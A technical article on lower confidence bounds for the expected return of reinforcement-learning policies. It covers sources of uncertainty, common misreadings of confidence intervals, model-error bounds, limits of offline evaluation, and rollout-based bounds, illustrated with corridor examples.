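# Lower Bounds on the Expected Performance of Reinforcement-Learning Policies in Uncertain Environments

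## Expected return, uncertainty and what a lower bound claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or an advertising system, learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment. Training produces a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Engineers usually judge a policy by its expected return, the total reward per episode averaged over the environment's randomness. They cannot observe that average, so they must estimate it from a limited number of test runs or calculate it from a model. The environment where the policy is deployed may also differ from the one where they tested it.

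A lower bound on the expected return is a value that the true average return equals or exceeds, under stated assumptions and usually with a stated level of confidence. It helps people decide whether to deploy a policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed one for online advertising, where a new policy that performs worse than the current one loses money. An estimate with no measure of its reliability gives little reason to take that risk.

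### Policy, environment and expected return

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each transition. Two numbers complete it: a horizon T, which limits the length of an episode, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Running a policy π in an MDP M for one episode yields a rollout, or trajectory, which is the record of the states, actions and rewards along the way. The return is the discounted sum of those rewards, and the expected return is the average over all the rollouts that π could produce in M:

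J_M(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

Where only one environment is in play, the subscript drops out and the symbol is J(π), or J for short.

A small example from Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, has an expected return that anyone can work out by hand. An agent starts at the left end of a corridor and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right end, and 0 otherwise. At each step it slips with probability p, and a slip ends the episode. The best policy is to move right every time, which takes 5 steps. Without discounting, the return of a rollout is 1 or 0, and the expected return is the probability of surviving all 5 steps:

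J(π) = (1 − p)⁵

A slip probability of 0.1 gives J = 0.59, and a slip probability of 0.02 gives J = 0.90.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Suppose first that the engineer knows that p is exactly 0.1. J is then known to be 0.59, but nobody can predict the outcome of the next episode, and no single episode returns 0.59. This unpredictability is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the environment is fully known. Slips are only one source of it. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) also lists random starting positions and noise in the sensors, actuators, reward signal and policy parameters.

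Now suppose the corridor has one fixed slip probability, which the engineer does not know. Six successes in ten rollouts fit p = 0.1 well, with a probability of 25%, but the same result has a probability of 15% if p is 0.15 and 12% if p is 0.05. Across these three values, J ranges from 0.44 to 0.77. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about which environment the engineer has. More rollouts in the same corridor reduce it.

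When every deployment brings a new corridor, the engineer has to sample many corridors to learn about the environment distribution. Suppose nine corridors in ten have slip probability p = 0.02 (J = 0.90) and the tenth has p = 0.2 (J = 0.33). A thousand rollouts in one corridor would estimate J precisely there but leave J in the next corridor unknown. Testing only in a corridor with the average slip probability, 0.038, would not be enough either, because it would give J = 0.82, whereas the average of J over the corridors is 0.85.

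Variation between environments also changes the problem for the agent. According to *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), an agent trained under a limited number of conditions faces a partly hidden environment when it meets new ones. Even if it observes the full state at every step, it cannot see which environment it is in.

### What a lower confidence bound claims

Let L be a number that some fixed procedure computes from data. L is a lower confidence bound on J(π) at confidence level 1 − δ if

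Pr[ L ≤ J(π) ] ≥ 1 − δ

for every value that J(π) might have. The random quantity in this statement is L, which changes with the data. J(π) is fixed and unknown.

For example, in the corridor with p = 0.1, J = 0.59. An engineer who does not know these values could run ten rollouts and compute a 95% bound with the exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson.

| Successes in ten rollouts | 95% lower bound on J | Probability of this result | Does J = 0.59 reach the bound? |
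|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.5% | no |
| 9 | 0.606 | 3.6% | no |
| 8 | 0.493 | 11.2% | yes |
| 7 or fewer | 0.393 or less | 84.8% | yes |

The procedure gives a false bound in 4.1% of data sets, within the permitted 5%. An engineer who sees ten successes will report that J is at least 0.741 with 95% confidence, and the report will be false. The 95% refers to how often the procedure gives a true bound across data sets, not to the probability that this particular report is true.

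*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) calls confusing these two things the fundamental confidence fallacy. Its simplest counterexample takes two observations from a continuous population and reports the whole number line if the first is larger and an empty interval otherwise. The interval contains the true mean half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval, but anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether it does. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, asked whether an interval already computed contains the true value with the stated probability, and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found this misreading in every population studied, including people with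 long experience.

For deployment decisions the difference can be large. Suppose that engineers test 1,000 policies with ten rollouts each, and that 990 of the policies have J = 0.59 and ten have J = 0.95. A policy passes if its 95% lower bound exceeds 0.6, which takes at least nine successes. About 40 of the weaker policies pass by luck, along with about nine of the better ones. The bounds are false for about 4% of all the policies tested, within the 5% error rate that a 95% bound allows, but they are false for about four in five of the policies that passed.

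*Confidence as Forecast* (Lee, 2026) disputes the orthodox view that one can attach no probability to a computed interval. It treats whether the interval covers the true value as a coin toss with a 95% chance of success, and shows that a forecast of 95% earns the best expected score under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. The expected squared error of that forecast is 0.0475, against 0.05 for always asserting that the interval covers. The argument is sound for someone who knows only that the procedure produced the interval. Lee also allows the forecast to change when the data carry further information, provided that the effect on coverage is the same whatever the true value is. A pass in the example above is further information, but how much it lowers the chance of coverage depends on the mix of good and weak policies, which ten rollouts do not reveal. The 95% forecast therefore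 suits a policy picked at random from all those tested, but not one picked because it passed.

A Bayesian credible bound does measure how likely a policy is to be good. It comes from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of J, updated on the data. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains that the probability in a credible interval is over the possible values of the unknown quantity, while in a confidence interval it is over the possible samples. A Bayesian who knew the mix of 990 and ten would conclude that a policy that passed had an 18% chance of being good.

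A credible bound's reliability depends on the prior, and its error rate in any particular environment need not match the nominal rate, a point that *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) makes about credible intervals in general. In the corridor, suppose that the Bayesian's prior makes every value of J equally likely. Eight successes in ten then give a 95% credible lower bound of 0.53. If J is actually 0.52, eight or more successes occur 7% of the time, so the bound is false more often than its nominal 5%. The binomial confidence bound is false in 1.5% of data sets at the same J. Averaged over corridors drawn from the prior, the credible bound is false exactly 5% of the time, but an engineer seldom has grounds for saying that the corridors come from that prior.

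### Valid, tight and vacuous bounds

A bounding procedure is valid if its error rate is at most δ whenever its assumptions hold. Validity alone is easy to achieve. For example, zero is a valid lower bound on any success rate, but it is vacuous because it is already known. A useful bound is also tight, meaning close to the true value.

Valid lower bounds computed from the same data can differ widely, as Thomas and colleagues showed on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They estimated a policy's expected return by reweighting 100,000 rollouts from a different policy. Returns were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimate was 0.191. Four concentration inequalities, the theorems used to compute bounds from samples, gave 95% lower bounds of 0.154, 0.055, −129,703 and −5,831,000. The two negative bounds are correct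 but useless, because returns on this scale cannot fall below 0.

Methods that produce tighter lower bounds sometimes fail more often than their stated confidence level allows. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often 95% lower bounds failed over a million trials on samples from a skewed distribution. The exact methods never failed, although a 95% bound may fail up to 5% of the time. Bounds from the t-test, which relies on an approximation, failed less than 5% of the time with few samples, and their failure rate approached 5% as the number of samples grew. Bounds from a bootstrap method, which resamples the data, failed slightly more than 5% of the time.

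### Three claims about expected return

A lower bound's validity also depends on where the data came from. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) bounds the performance of robot policies using a small number of rollouts, and explicitly limits those bounds to the environment where the rollouts were collected. A certificate (a lower bound stated with its confidence level and assumptions) must therefore specify the environments it covers.

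A single-environment bound states that J_M(π) ≥ L for one fixed environment M. In a corridor with p = 0.02, the bound holds for any L up to 0.90. Thomas and colleagues bound J_M(π) for a single environment in this way. Methods that assume the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities, such as those using interval MDPs, give a bound that holds for every environment in the set.

A mean bound concerns the average over an environment distribution D:

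E_{M∼D}[ J_M(π) ] ≥ L

With nine good corridors for every bad one, the true average is 0.85, but performance in some corridors can be much worse.

A threshold bound limits how often the policy falls short. The user fixes a required level B, and the claim is that a newly drawn environment meets it with probability at least 1 − ε:

Pr_{M∼D}[ J_M(π) ≥ B ] ≥ 1 − ε

Schnitzer and colleagues compute this guarantee, with ε as an upper bound on the violation risk. The risk ε concerns the next environment, while δ concerns the chance that the sampled environments and rollouts were misleading enough to make the guarantee false. In the mixture, with B = 0.9, the true violation risk is 0.1 because one corridor in ten is bad. More data can bring the certified ε down towards 0.1, but not validly below it. The method returns ε = 1, which is vacuous, when no sampled environment has a lower bound that reaches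 B.

A threshold bound implies a mean bound if returns have a known minimum m. Environments that meet the threshold contribute at least B each, the rest contribute at least m, and the rest make up at most a fraction ε. Hence

E_{M∼D}[ J_M(π) ] ≥ (1 − ε)B + εm

For B = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and m = 0, the mean is at least 0.81, and its true value is 0.85. The mean bound holds whenever the threshold bound does, so deriving it does not lower the confidence. The mean bound depends heavily on the minimum, however. If a failure could return −100 instead of 0, the same certificate would guarantee only that the mean is at least −9.19, and with no minimum it would guarantee nothing about the mean.

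Going from a bound on the mean to a bound on the probability of reaching a threshold B loses more information. If the mean is at least μ and no environment gives a return above 1, the probability of reaching B is at least (μ − B)/(1 − B). A mean of 0.85 guarantees that about 69% of corridors reach B = 0.5, although 90% do in the mixture. For B = 0.9 the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

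### Single episodes and learning algorithms

All three claims concern averages over episodes. A policy with J = 0.9 in the corridor still fails one episode in ten. Flageat and colleagues give the example of two breakfast robots with equal expected return. The first cooks superbly 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while the second makes a plainer breakfast every morning. To distinguish such policies, they score each one by its mean return minus a multiple of the spread of its returns. They call this score a "lower confidence bound", but it has no δ. It penalises aleatoric variation, which more rollouts can measure more precisely but cannot reduce.

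A guarantee about one episode takes the form Pr[ return ≥ t ] ≥ 1 − δ, where the probability covers both the draw of the environment and the rollout in it, and δ here bounds the chance that an episode returns less than t. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend it for one-shot uses such as medical decisions, and the threshold bound for sustained uses, such as a warehouse robot whose long-run throughput matters more than occasional mistakes. The single-episode guarantee also uses data less efficiently. Standard bounds need independent samples, and two rollouts in the same environment are not independent, so each sampled environment supplies only one usable rollout. When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in the corridor, the mean bound already provides a single-episode guarantee, because a mean of 0.85 over corridors is the probability that one episode in a new corridor succeeds.

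Much of reinforcement-learning theory concerns guarantees for learning algorithms rather than finished policies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys the main ones. Regret is the reward an algorithm forgoes by acting suboptimally while it learns. Under a sample-complexity guarantee, also called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that after a given number of episodes the algorithm will output a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. (Here ε is a distance from the optimum, not a violation risk.) Both compare performance with the optimum, which may itself be poor. In a corridor with p = 0.3 the best policy has J = 0.17, so a policy within 0.01 of optimal would meet the guarantee and still fail more than four times in five.

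Some algorithms do guarantee an absolute level of performance. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) lets the user choose a minimum performance and returns a policy below it with probability at most δ. Here δ limits how often the whole process of choosing and testing a policy makes this error over repeated draws of the data. As with the 1,000 tested policies, δ does not measure the chance that a policy the algorithm has already returned falls below the minimum.

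## Why uncertain environments make policies hard to evaluate

### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Testing a policy can mislead even in the environment where the policy will run. Suppose a policy earns 1 in most episodes but loses 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 on average. Its expected return is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001, or about 0. There is a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that 100 rollouts include no failures, in which case the average return is 1. A single failure lowers the average to −9.01, and more failures lower it further, so no set of 100 rollouts gives an average close to the true value.

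A lower bound based on the spread of the observed returns does not help. If 100 rollouts all return 1, the spread is zero and a t-test puts the 95% lower bound at 1, which is above the true expected return. This error occurs in 90% of data sets, although a 95% bound should be wrong in at most 5%. The exact binomial method remains valid but is too loose to be useful. After 100 rollouts without a failure, it cannot rule out a failure rate of 2.95%, which would make the expected return −28.5. Even calculating that figure requires the engineer to know how much a failure lowers the return without having seen one. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3,000 rollouts.

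According to Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, one reason to prove properties of a trained policy mathematically is that testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. They add that small errors can accumulate over a long episode, so a policy that passes a check at every step may still fail.

### Policies that respond differently to the same noise

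The same noise can spread the returns of one policy much more than those of another. Flageat and colleagues measured this on simulated robots by running each trained policy 256 times and calculating the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between a return and the median return. When noise was added to the actions of Ant, a four-legged walking robot, the deviation was 0.87 for policies from evolution strategies, which learn by randomly perturbing the policy's parameters. It was 119.22 for policies from soft actor-critic, a gradient-based algorithm. The spread also depends on the task. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the corresponding figures were 182.33 and 209.95.

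The precision of an average depends on the spread of the returns divided by the square root of the number of rollouts. If the two Ant distributions have the same shape, an engineer needs (119.22 / 0.87)², or about 19,000, times as many rollouts to estimate the more variable policy's expected return equally precisely. A number of test runs that is enough for one policy can therefore be far too small for another. A wide spread alone is not a reason to reject a policy. The soft actor-critic policies, whose returns varied more, also had the higher average return on this task, 6,752 against 4,349.

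Flageat and colleagues chose the median absolute deviation because outliers barely affect it, but for the same reason it is insensitive to rare failures. The returns of the policy that loses 1,000 once in 1,000 episodes have a median absolute deviation of 0 and a standard deviation of 31.6.

### Choosing the best of many policies

Engineers usually test several policies and keep the one with the best score. Suppose they test 20 policies, each with a true success rate of 0.5, on 100 rollouts each. Each observed success rate has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the highest of the 20 is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.59. The selected policy's score therefore overstates its true success rate by about 0.09 on average.

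Selecting the best-scoring policy also invalidates its confidence bound. With the exact binomial method, a policy needs at least 59 successes for its 95% lower bound to exceed 0.5, and each policy has a 4.4% chance of that. The chance that at least one of the 20 policies reaches 59 is 1 − 0.956²⁰, or about 60%, so an engineer who reports only the best scorer's bound reports a false one that often.

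Selecting the policy with the highest average return tends to favour policies with more variable returns, because chance shifts their averages further. It also favours policies whose risks rarely appear in rollouts. The policy with the rare loss of 1,000 beats one that always earns 0.9 in 90% of comparisons over 100 rollouts, although its expected return is 0.9 lower. Fresh rollouts of the winner would correct the score of 0.59 in the first example, but in the second they would probably still not include the failure.

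### Small errors in a model

Engineers often test a policy in a simulator or a model learned from data because real rollouts are slow or dangerous. The model's transition probabilities are never exactly right. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much these errors can change a policy's expected return.

Let V(s) be the expected discounted return of policy π from state s in the real environment, and V̂(s) the same quantity in the model. P(s′|s) and P̂(s′|s) are the probabilities of moving from s to s′ under π, and R(s) and R̂(s) are the expected rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and episodes have no time limit, so neither value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that at every state

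|R(s) − R̂(s)| ≤ e_R  and  Σ_s′ |P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)| ≤ e_T

The lemma then states that, from every state,

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γe_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s)V(s′), which splits a value into the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting the model's version and rearranging gives three terms:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

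- The reward term is at most e_R.
- In the transition term, subtracting a constant from V changes nothing, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size. The term is therefore at most γe_T / (2(1 − γ)).
- The last term is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest difference in value at any state.

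Together these give Δ ≤ e_R + γe_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, the maximum value is 100. Suppose the model's rewards are exact and e_T = 0.01, meaning that at each state the model assigns at most half a percentage point of probability to the wrong next states. The lemma allows a value error of up to 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, so a policy with a value of 80 in the simulator is guaranteed a value of only 30.5 in reality.

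No pair of environments actually differs by 49.5 under these conditions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the classic proof counts the transition error afresh at every step, until the misplaced probability adds up to more than 1. They track the overlap between the real and modelled state distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − e_T/2 of it survives each step, which leads to the bound

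|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_T/2))

For the same numbers, the tight bound is 33.1, and a two-state example reaches it exactly. In the simulator, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 100. In reality, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and staying there forever, which reduces the value to 66.9. The policy worth 80 in the simulator is now guaranteed to be worth at least 46.9 in reality. The tight bound improves more on the classic bound when the model is worse. At e_T = 0.0202, the classic bound reaches 100 and so guarantees nothing, while the tight bound is 50.

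The length of the task matters as much as the size of the error. In the corridor, where the agent must move right without slipping, a simulated slip probability of 0.001 and a real one of 0.006 give e_T = 0.01. Over 5 steps, the success rate is 0.995 in the simulator and 0.970 in reality, but over 100 steps, the rates are 0.905 and 0.548.

Since nobody can tighten Lobel and Parr's bound under the same assumptions, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement has to come from how engineers train the simulator. Another option is to measure the error differently. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions that π visits in the model, instead of the largest error anywhere. Its constant is twice as large, but errors at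 states and actions that π never visits in the model no longer count. For a model learned from data, the bound then depends on whether the data include the states and actions that π does visit.

### Data from another policy

A policy's actions help determine which states it reaches. Logs from the behaviour policy, which collected the data, may therefore contain little or no information about the states that a different evaluation policy would reach. Suppose the corridor begins with a fork, where the behaviour policy always turns left and the evaluation policy always turns right. After a million rollouts of the behaviour policy, the success rate on the left is known very precisely, but the rate on the right could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without further assumptions, the highest valid lower bound on the evaluation policy's success rate is 0.

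The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient C, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's probability under the evaluation policy to its probability in the data. Many theorems use the largest ratio over every possible policy instead. If the evaluation policy always turns right and the behaviour policy does so in 1% of episodes, C is 100, and 10,000 rollouts contain about 100 useful ones. If the behaviour policy never turns right, C is infinite. According to Steier, no method can then reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions, however much data it has.

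Coverage can deteriorate quickly as episodes get longer. A behaviour policy that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin follows any given sequence of 20 actions about once in a million episodes. If every sequence leads to a different state, C exceeds a million. Importance weights, which adjust logged returns for the difference between two policies, cannot replace observations missing from the log.

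### Why good features are not enough

Most realistic environments have too many states for a data set to include them all. Engineers therefore describe each state-action pair by a list of d numbers, called features, so that what they learn in one state carries over to others. They estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the simplest case Q is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the features, so the data only have to determine d weights for each step.

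Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that estimating a policy's value from a fixed dataset can fail badly even under two favourable assumptions. The first, called realizability, is that every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in the features. The second is that the data are spread as evenly as possible over all d feature directions, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d, its maximum possible value. In a one-step task, these assumptions make ordinary linear regression accurate with a modest amount of data. In a task of H steps, any method needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

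The proof builds an environment in which a tiny, almost unmeasurable reward determines the policy's value. Let k = d/2. Each step has k ordinary states and one special state. The evaluation policy starts in the special state, and every action there leads to the next special state. The data contain only actions taken in ordinary states, which give zero reward until the last step and then give a reward of either 1 or −1, with mean r.

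The special state's feature vector is the sum of the feature vectors of k ordinary states, divided by √k. Because Q is linear and the ordinary states all have the same value for the relevant action, the special state's value must be √k times that of an ordinary state. That action leads from an ordinary state to the next special state, so the factor √k applies again at every step. Over H steps, the value of the evaluation policy becomes r × k^(H/2).

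The policy is worth 0 in an environment where r = 0 and 1 in an environment where r = k^(−H/2), but the data differ only in the last rewards, which behave like a fair coin in the first environment and a very slightly biased coin in the second. Telling these coins apart takes on the order of 1/r² = kᴴ samples. With 20 features and 10 steps, the environment has only 110 states, but r is 0.00001 and the number of samples is on the order of ten billion. Running the policy once would show which environment it is in, because the rewards in the special states are not random.

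The same limit applies to lower confidence bounds. With far fewer samples, the two environments produce almost indistinguishable data. A valid 95% bound exceeds 0 at most 5% of the time when the policy is worth 0, so it can exceed 0 only slightly more often when the policy is worth 1.

The theorem shows that no method relying on these two assumptions alone can be efficient. This includes least-squares policy evaluation, which fits the weights by regression from the last step back to the first. Its estimates are right on average, but in this environment their typical error grows by a factor of √k at each step. Wang and colleagues give a second example, in which the data come from an actual behaviour policy and linearity holds only for the evaluation policy. This case also requires exponentially many samples.

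Wang and colleagues identify two stronger conditions that make least-squares evaluation efficient. The first is that the data closely resemble what the evaluation policy would encounter. Their error bound multiplies together a mismatch factor for each step, so a factor of 1.1 per step becomes about 13,800 over 100 steps. The second is completeness, which requires that using any linear estimate of later values to calculate values one step earlier gives another linear function. Completeness stops errors from multiplying, but Steier warns that engineers can rarely check it.

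### What whole trajectories add

Data that cover every feature direction can miss important states, as they do in this construction, where C is infinite. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that a finite C does not solve the problem. In the environments it constructs, C is at most 16 and the available functions can represent Q for every policy, but any method still needs a number of samples that grows at least as the cube root of the number of states. The main theorem concerns finding a good policy, and the paper extends the construction to policy evaluation and linear features. The difficulty arises because the data include states no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter.

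The data in these results consist of separate transitions, each recording a single step. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, showed that whole trajectories can restore efficiency. They assume a known behaviour policy, a finite C over all policies, and a Q that is linear for every policy. An estimate within e of the true value, with high probability, then takes on the order of

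C⁵H⁷d³ / e²

trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear in the formula.

Trajectories help with states where the choice of action hardly affects the total return. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives 0.5 now and 0.5 later. Both have Q = 1, so the two actions can share the same features and Q is still represented perfectly. But no weighted sum of those features can give the two different immediate rewards, so completeness fails and the usual guarantee for step-by-step regression no longer holds. The method of Tkachuk and colleagues skips such states. It adds up the recorded rewards until the trajectory reaches a state where the choice does matter, and uses an estimated value only from there. This requires consecutive steps from the same episode. The states to skip are not known in advance, so the method computes estimates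 under many possible skipping rules.

This theorem is consistent with the exponential lower bound because the two make different assumptions about coverage. C is infinite in both of Wang and colleagues' examples. In the main example, the data never include an action taken in the special states, where the evaluation policy spends the whole episode. No behaviour policy with the same starting state could have produced those data, because it too would have stayed in the special states. In the second example, the data come from a behaviour policy, but that policy never takes the evaluation policy's action in the states that matter.

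Even with good coverage and whole trajectories, evaluation can take exponentially many samples if the available functions can represent Q only for the evaluation policy. Tkachuk and colleagues cite a 2024 proof of this by Jia and co-authors.

| Result | Policies whose Q the functions can represent | What the data cover | Form of the data | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main theorem | all | every feature direction | separate transitions | exponential in H |
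| Foster and colleagues | all | every reachable state and action | separate transitions | grows with the number of states |
| Jia and co-authors | evaluation policy only | every reachable state and action | whole trajectories | exponential in H |
| Tkachuk and colleagues | all, with linear functions | every reachable state and action | whole trajectories, known behaviour policy | polynomial in C, H, d and 1/e |

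"Efficient" here describes how the number of trajectories required grows, and that number can still be impractically large. With two actions, C is at least 2, because some policy always takes the action the behaviour policy takes less often. For C = 2, 20 features, 10 steps and an error of 1 on returns of up to 10, the formula gives about 2.6 trillion trajectories before constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps multiplies that figure by 128. In Wang and colleagues' example, the same change raises the number of samples required from the order of 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

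## Bounds from running the policy

The most direct way to bound a policy's expected return J is to run the policy. An engineer fixes the policy, collects m independent rollouts in the test environment or a simulator, and records the returns X₁, …, X_m. A formula then turns the returns into a lower confidence bound L on J. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat the simulator as a random number generator that produces one score per rollout. The formula does not depend on the policy's network or the environment's physics, so a more complex robot does not need more rollouts.

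Vincent and colleagues state two assumptions behind such a bound. The simulator must match the environment where the policy will run, including its randomness, and the rollouts must be independent draws from the same distribution. Each rollout therefore needs a fresh starting state and fresh noise. Tests on a physical robot break the second assumption if, for example, the battery drains over successive rollouts.

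The bound L applies to the distribution that the rollouts sample. It is a single-environment bound if friction is the same in every rollout, and a mean bound if the simulator draws a new friction coefficient each time.

### Four formulas

Hoeffding's inequality needs only a range [a, b] that is certain to contain every return. With X̄ as the average return, the bound is

L = X̄ − (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

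High and low returns tend to cancel, so the average of many independent returns is rarely far from J. The margin is large enough for the widest possible spread, in which half the returns equal a and half equal b. For 90 successes in 100 rollouts at 95% confidence, the margin is 0.122 and the lower bound L is 0.778.

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies when every return is 1 or 0. The number of successes then has a binomial distribution, and L is the success rate at which a result this good would have a probability of only δ:

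Pr[ Bin(m, L) ≥ number of successes ] = δ

For 90 successes in 100, L is 0.836. Hoeffding's bound is lower because it allows for returns with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a policy that succeeds 90% of the time has returns with a standard deviation of 0.3. According to Vincent and colleagues, no other method can improve on Clopper–Pearson without adding randomness to the calculation.

An empirical Bernstein bound measures the spread instead of assuming the worst. In the version that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, V is the sample variance of the returns and

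L = X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / m ) − 7(b − a) ln(2/δ) / ( 3(m − 1) )

The last term accounts for spread that the sample may have missed. It is large for small samples but shrinks as 1/m, while the other term shrinks only as 1/√m. For 90 successes in 100, the last term is 0.087 and the other is 0.082, which gives L = 0.731.

Anderson's bound starts from the whole distribution of returns. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ (for δ up to 0.5), the true proportion of returns at or below x exceeds the observed proportion by at most

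g = √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

for every x at once. The worst distribution that fits this limit takes the best fraction g of the observed returns and moves them down to the minimum, a. Its mean is the bound. If X₍₁₎ is the highest return, X₍₂₎ the next highest and so on, and k is the smallest index with k/m ≥ g, then

L = g·a + (k/m − g) X₍ₖ₎ + ( X₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + X₍ₘ₎ ) / m

For 90 successes in 100, this moves a probability of 0.122 from 1 to 0, which gives 0.778, the same as Hoeffding's bound. Anderson's bound is never lower than Hoeffding's, and it is higher when the highest observed returns are well below the maximum b. The formula does not use b, so the engineer does not need to know it.

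The table adds a larger sample and a second policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second policy's return is 0.5 in 90% of rollouts and 0.3 in the rest.

| 95% lower bound | 90 successes in 100 | 9,000 successes in 10,000 | Second policy, 100 rollouts | Second policy, 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Hoeffding | 0.778 | 0.888 | 0.358 | 0.468 |
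| Clopper–Pearson | 0.836 | 0.895 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.731 | 0.891 | 0.377 | 0.478 |
| Anderson | 0.778 | 0.888 | 0.419 | 0.474 |

Clopper–Pearson is the best choice when each rollout is scored only as a success or failure. For graded returns, Anderson's bound is the highest of the three with 100 rollouts, and empirical Bernstein is the highest with 10,000. The engineer has to choose the formula before seeing the data, because calculating three 95% bounds and reporting the highest could raise the error rate to as much as 15%.

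### How many rollouts a margin costs

Rearranging Hoeffding's formula gives the number of rollouts for a margin of t:

m = (b − a)² ln(1/δ) / 2t²

With returns scaled from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 150 rollouts, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of rollouts by only 2.3.

Hoeffding's bound needs more rollouts when the range of possible returns is wide. The policy that earns 1 in most episodes and loses 1,000 in one out of 1,000 has a range of 1,001. After 100 rollouts that each return 1, the bound is 1 − 1,001 × 0.122 = −121.5, although the true J is about 0. Reducing the margin to 1 takes about 1.5 million rollouts.

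The other formulas need far fewer rollouts if failures occur in the sample at about their true rate. Empirical Bernstein reaches a margin of 1 after about 21,000 rollouts, because the standard deviation of the returns is 31.6 rather than the 500 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Clopper–Pearson needs about 6,000, but only if the engineer knows that every failure lowers the return by exactly the same amount.

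All these calculations require the engineer to know the worst possible return. Vincent and colleagues explain why every bound on the mean needs some knowledge of this kind. For any value a formula gives, some distribution has a small probability of a loss so large that the true mean falls below that value, and a sample will usually not include that loss. They suggest adding up the worst possible rewards at each step or, where this is difficult, clipping the scores to a chosen range.

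If the engineer records every loss greater than 10 as a loss of 10, the bound applies to the mean clipped return, which is 0.989 for the rare-failure policy. A valid lower bound on this mean can be far above the policy's actual expected return. Clipping very high returns is safe because it can only lower the mean.

### Bounds on the worst episodes

Besides the mean, Vincent and colleagues bound the value at risk, the conditional value at risk, and the probability of failure. Their upper bounds on cost become lower bounds on return when a return is treated as a negative cost. With τ = 0.7, the value at risk is the return that 70% of episodes reach or exceed, and the conditional value at risk is the average return over the worst 30%. They bound the probability of failure with Clopper–Pearson.

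The bound on the value at risk is one of the observed returns. With the returns sorted from best to worst, it is the k-th, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

Pr[ Bin(m, τ) ≤ k − 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

For 100 rollouts, τ = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, k is 75. With 80% confidence, at least 70% of episodes do at least as well as the 75th best rollout. The bound holds however low the returns in the remaining episodes are, so it does not require a lower limit on returns.

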